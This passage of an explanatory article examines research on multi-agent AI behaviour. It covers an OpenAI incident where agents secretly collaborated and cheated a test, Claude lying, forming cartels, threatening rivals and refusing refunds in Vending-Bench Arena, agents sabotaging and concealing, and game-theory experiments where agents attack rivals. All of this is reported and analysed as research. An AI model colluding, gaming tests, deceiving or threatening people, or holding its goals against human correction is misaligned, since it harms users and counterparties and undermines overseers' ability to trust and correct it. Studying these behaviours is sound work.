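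OpenAI has confirmed part of this account. It trains agents to work together, and it believes their secret collaboration started as a generalisation of that training. It has not said whether the agents shared rewards. A commenter on the post argues that shared rewards may be unnecessary, because agents that learn to follow a coordinator's instructions might also follow a stranger's. If so, agents should sacrifice more when recruiters push harder, whereas agents that had learned to value the group's success should do so when the group would gain more. METR's report contains examples of both.

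According to i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026), the sociologist Or Rubin also considers group rewards a possible cause, and suggests two others. The agents may have given in to pressure because their training made them agreeable, or they may have picked up solidarity from human writing. These explanations all involve habits, and none requires an agent to have worked out that sacrifice would serve its goals.

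The agents' interests also overlapped much more than those of two AIs that want the same data centres. One agent could pass the test without making another fail, and a method of cheating that worked for one would work for many. Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the same inquiry, that most of the activity came from a single unreleased OpenAI model and about 5% from GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident may therefore reflect how OpenAI trained one model more than how AIs in general treat each other.

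### Ruthlessness in business

Training can make agents more ruthless as well as more loyal. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, AI agents run competing vending machine businesses. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that Claude often lied there, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds.

Anthropic traced this conduct to two kinds of training, one in running a business and one in resisting hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Claude Opus 4.8's training, so making a model capable enough to run a business does not inevitably lead it to lie and make threats.

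Anderson, who works on research strategy at the Cooperative AI Foundation, sees a dilemma for developers. An agent that others can easily exploit is of little use in a competitive market, but training it to resist exploitation may also teach it to threaten and deceive, and make it hold on to its goals more stubbornly, even when a human wants to change them. Agents trained to cooperate, on the other hand, may collude when they should work separately.

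### From these agents to more capable ones

How often an agent attacks depends heavily on what else it can do. Chupilkin's agents could not offer a deal, withdraw or build defences, so an agent that feared an attack could only strike first or wait. In Anthropic's experiment, where the agents could try anything, they did a great deal of damage but often found a way to stop. When Smith and colleagues told assistants to negotiate fairly over a meeting time, the assistants nearly always found the one hour that suited both sides. The 65% attack rate in Chupilkin's two-move game therefore can't be used to estimate how often AIs would fight if they could bargain.

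The number of games can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Chupilkin's 320 games used only four models, and copies of one model tend to act alike. When Anthropic asked 30 agents to build a game, 18 independently chose the same name for their version of the code. Models from different companies probably share many habits too, because they learn from much of the same text. Copies do not always act alike, though, since in 25 of Chupilkin's 80 basic games one copy attacked and the other did not.

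That shared text includes the theory that the experiments test. GPT-5 used the term "maximin", Gemini wrote that it would use backward induction, and Payne's models argued about credibility much as Schelling did. Models that behave as the theory predicts may be repeating what their training text says about conflict, so the experiments are weaker evidence that the theory holds for any rational agent. The theory could still be a good guide to how future AIs will behave if they are trained on the same text.

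Real incidents have fewer of these problems, because nobody designed them to produce a conflict. Anthropic based its experiment with three copies on behaviour it had seen in actual use, and the agents in the OpenAI incident attacked a real company. These cases are better evidence that agents will sabotage, conceal and collude without instructions. But developers and journalists tend to report the most alarming incidents, so they are weak evidence of how common this behaviour is.

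It is also unclear whether greater ability makes agents more peaceful. Newer Claude models reached more truces than older ones, which might mean they understood their rivals better. Anthropic suspects that agents make peace when they consider what others want and how those others will react. But these models all came from one company, which also changed its training methods between versions. The more capable models could also take forceful action more quickly.

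Better reasoning can lead agents to stop fighting or to start, depending on the situation. In Anthropic's experiment, copies stopped fighting once they understood that the others were only following instructions. In Chupilkin's games with a known end, careful reasoning led agents to attack at once. Even Sonnet, which never attacked in the basic game, attacked or came under attack in every one of these games. A far more capable agent might notice that this reasoning makes both sides lose and look for a way to commit itself to not attacking, but Chupilkin's agents had no way to do that.
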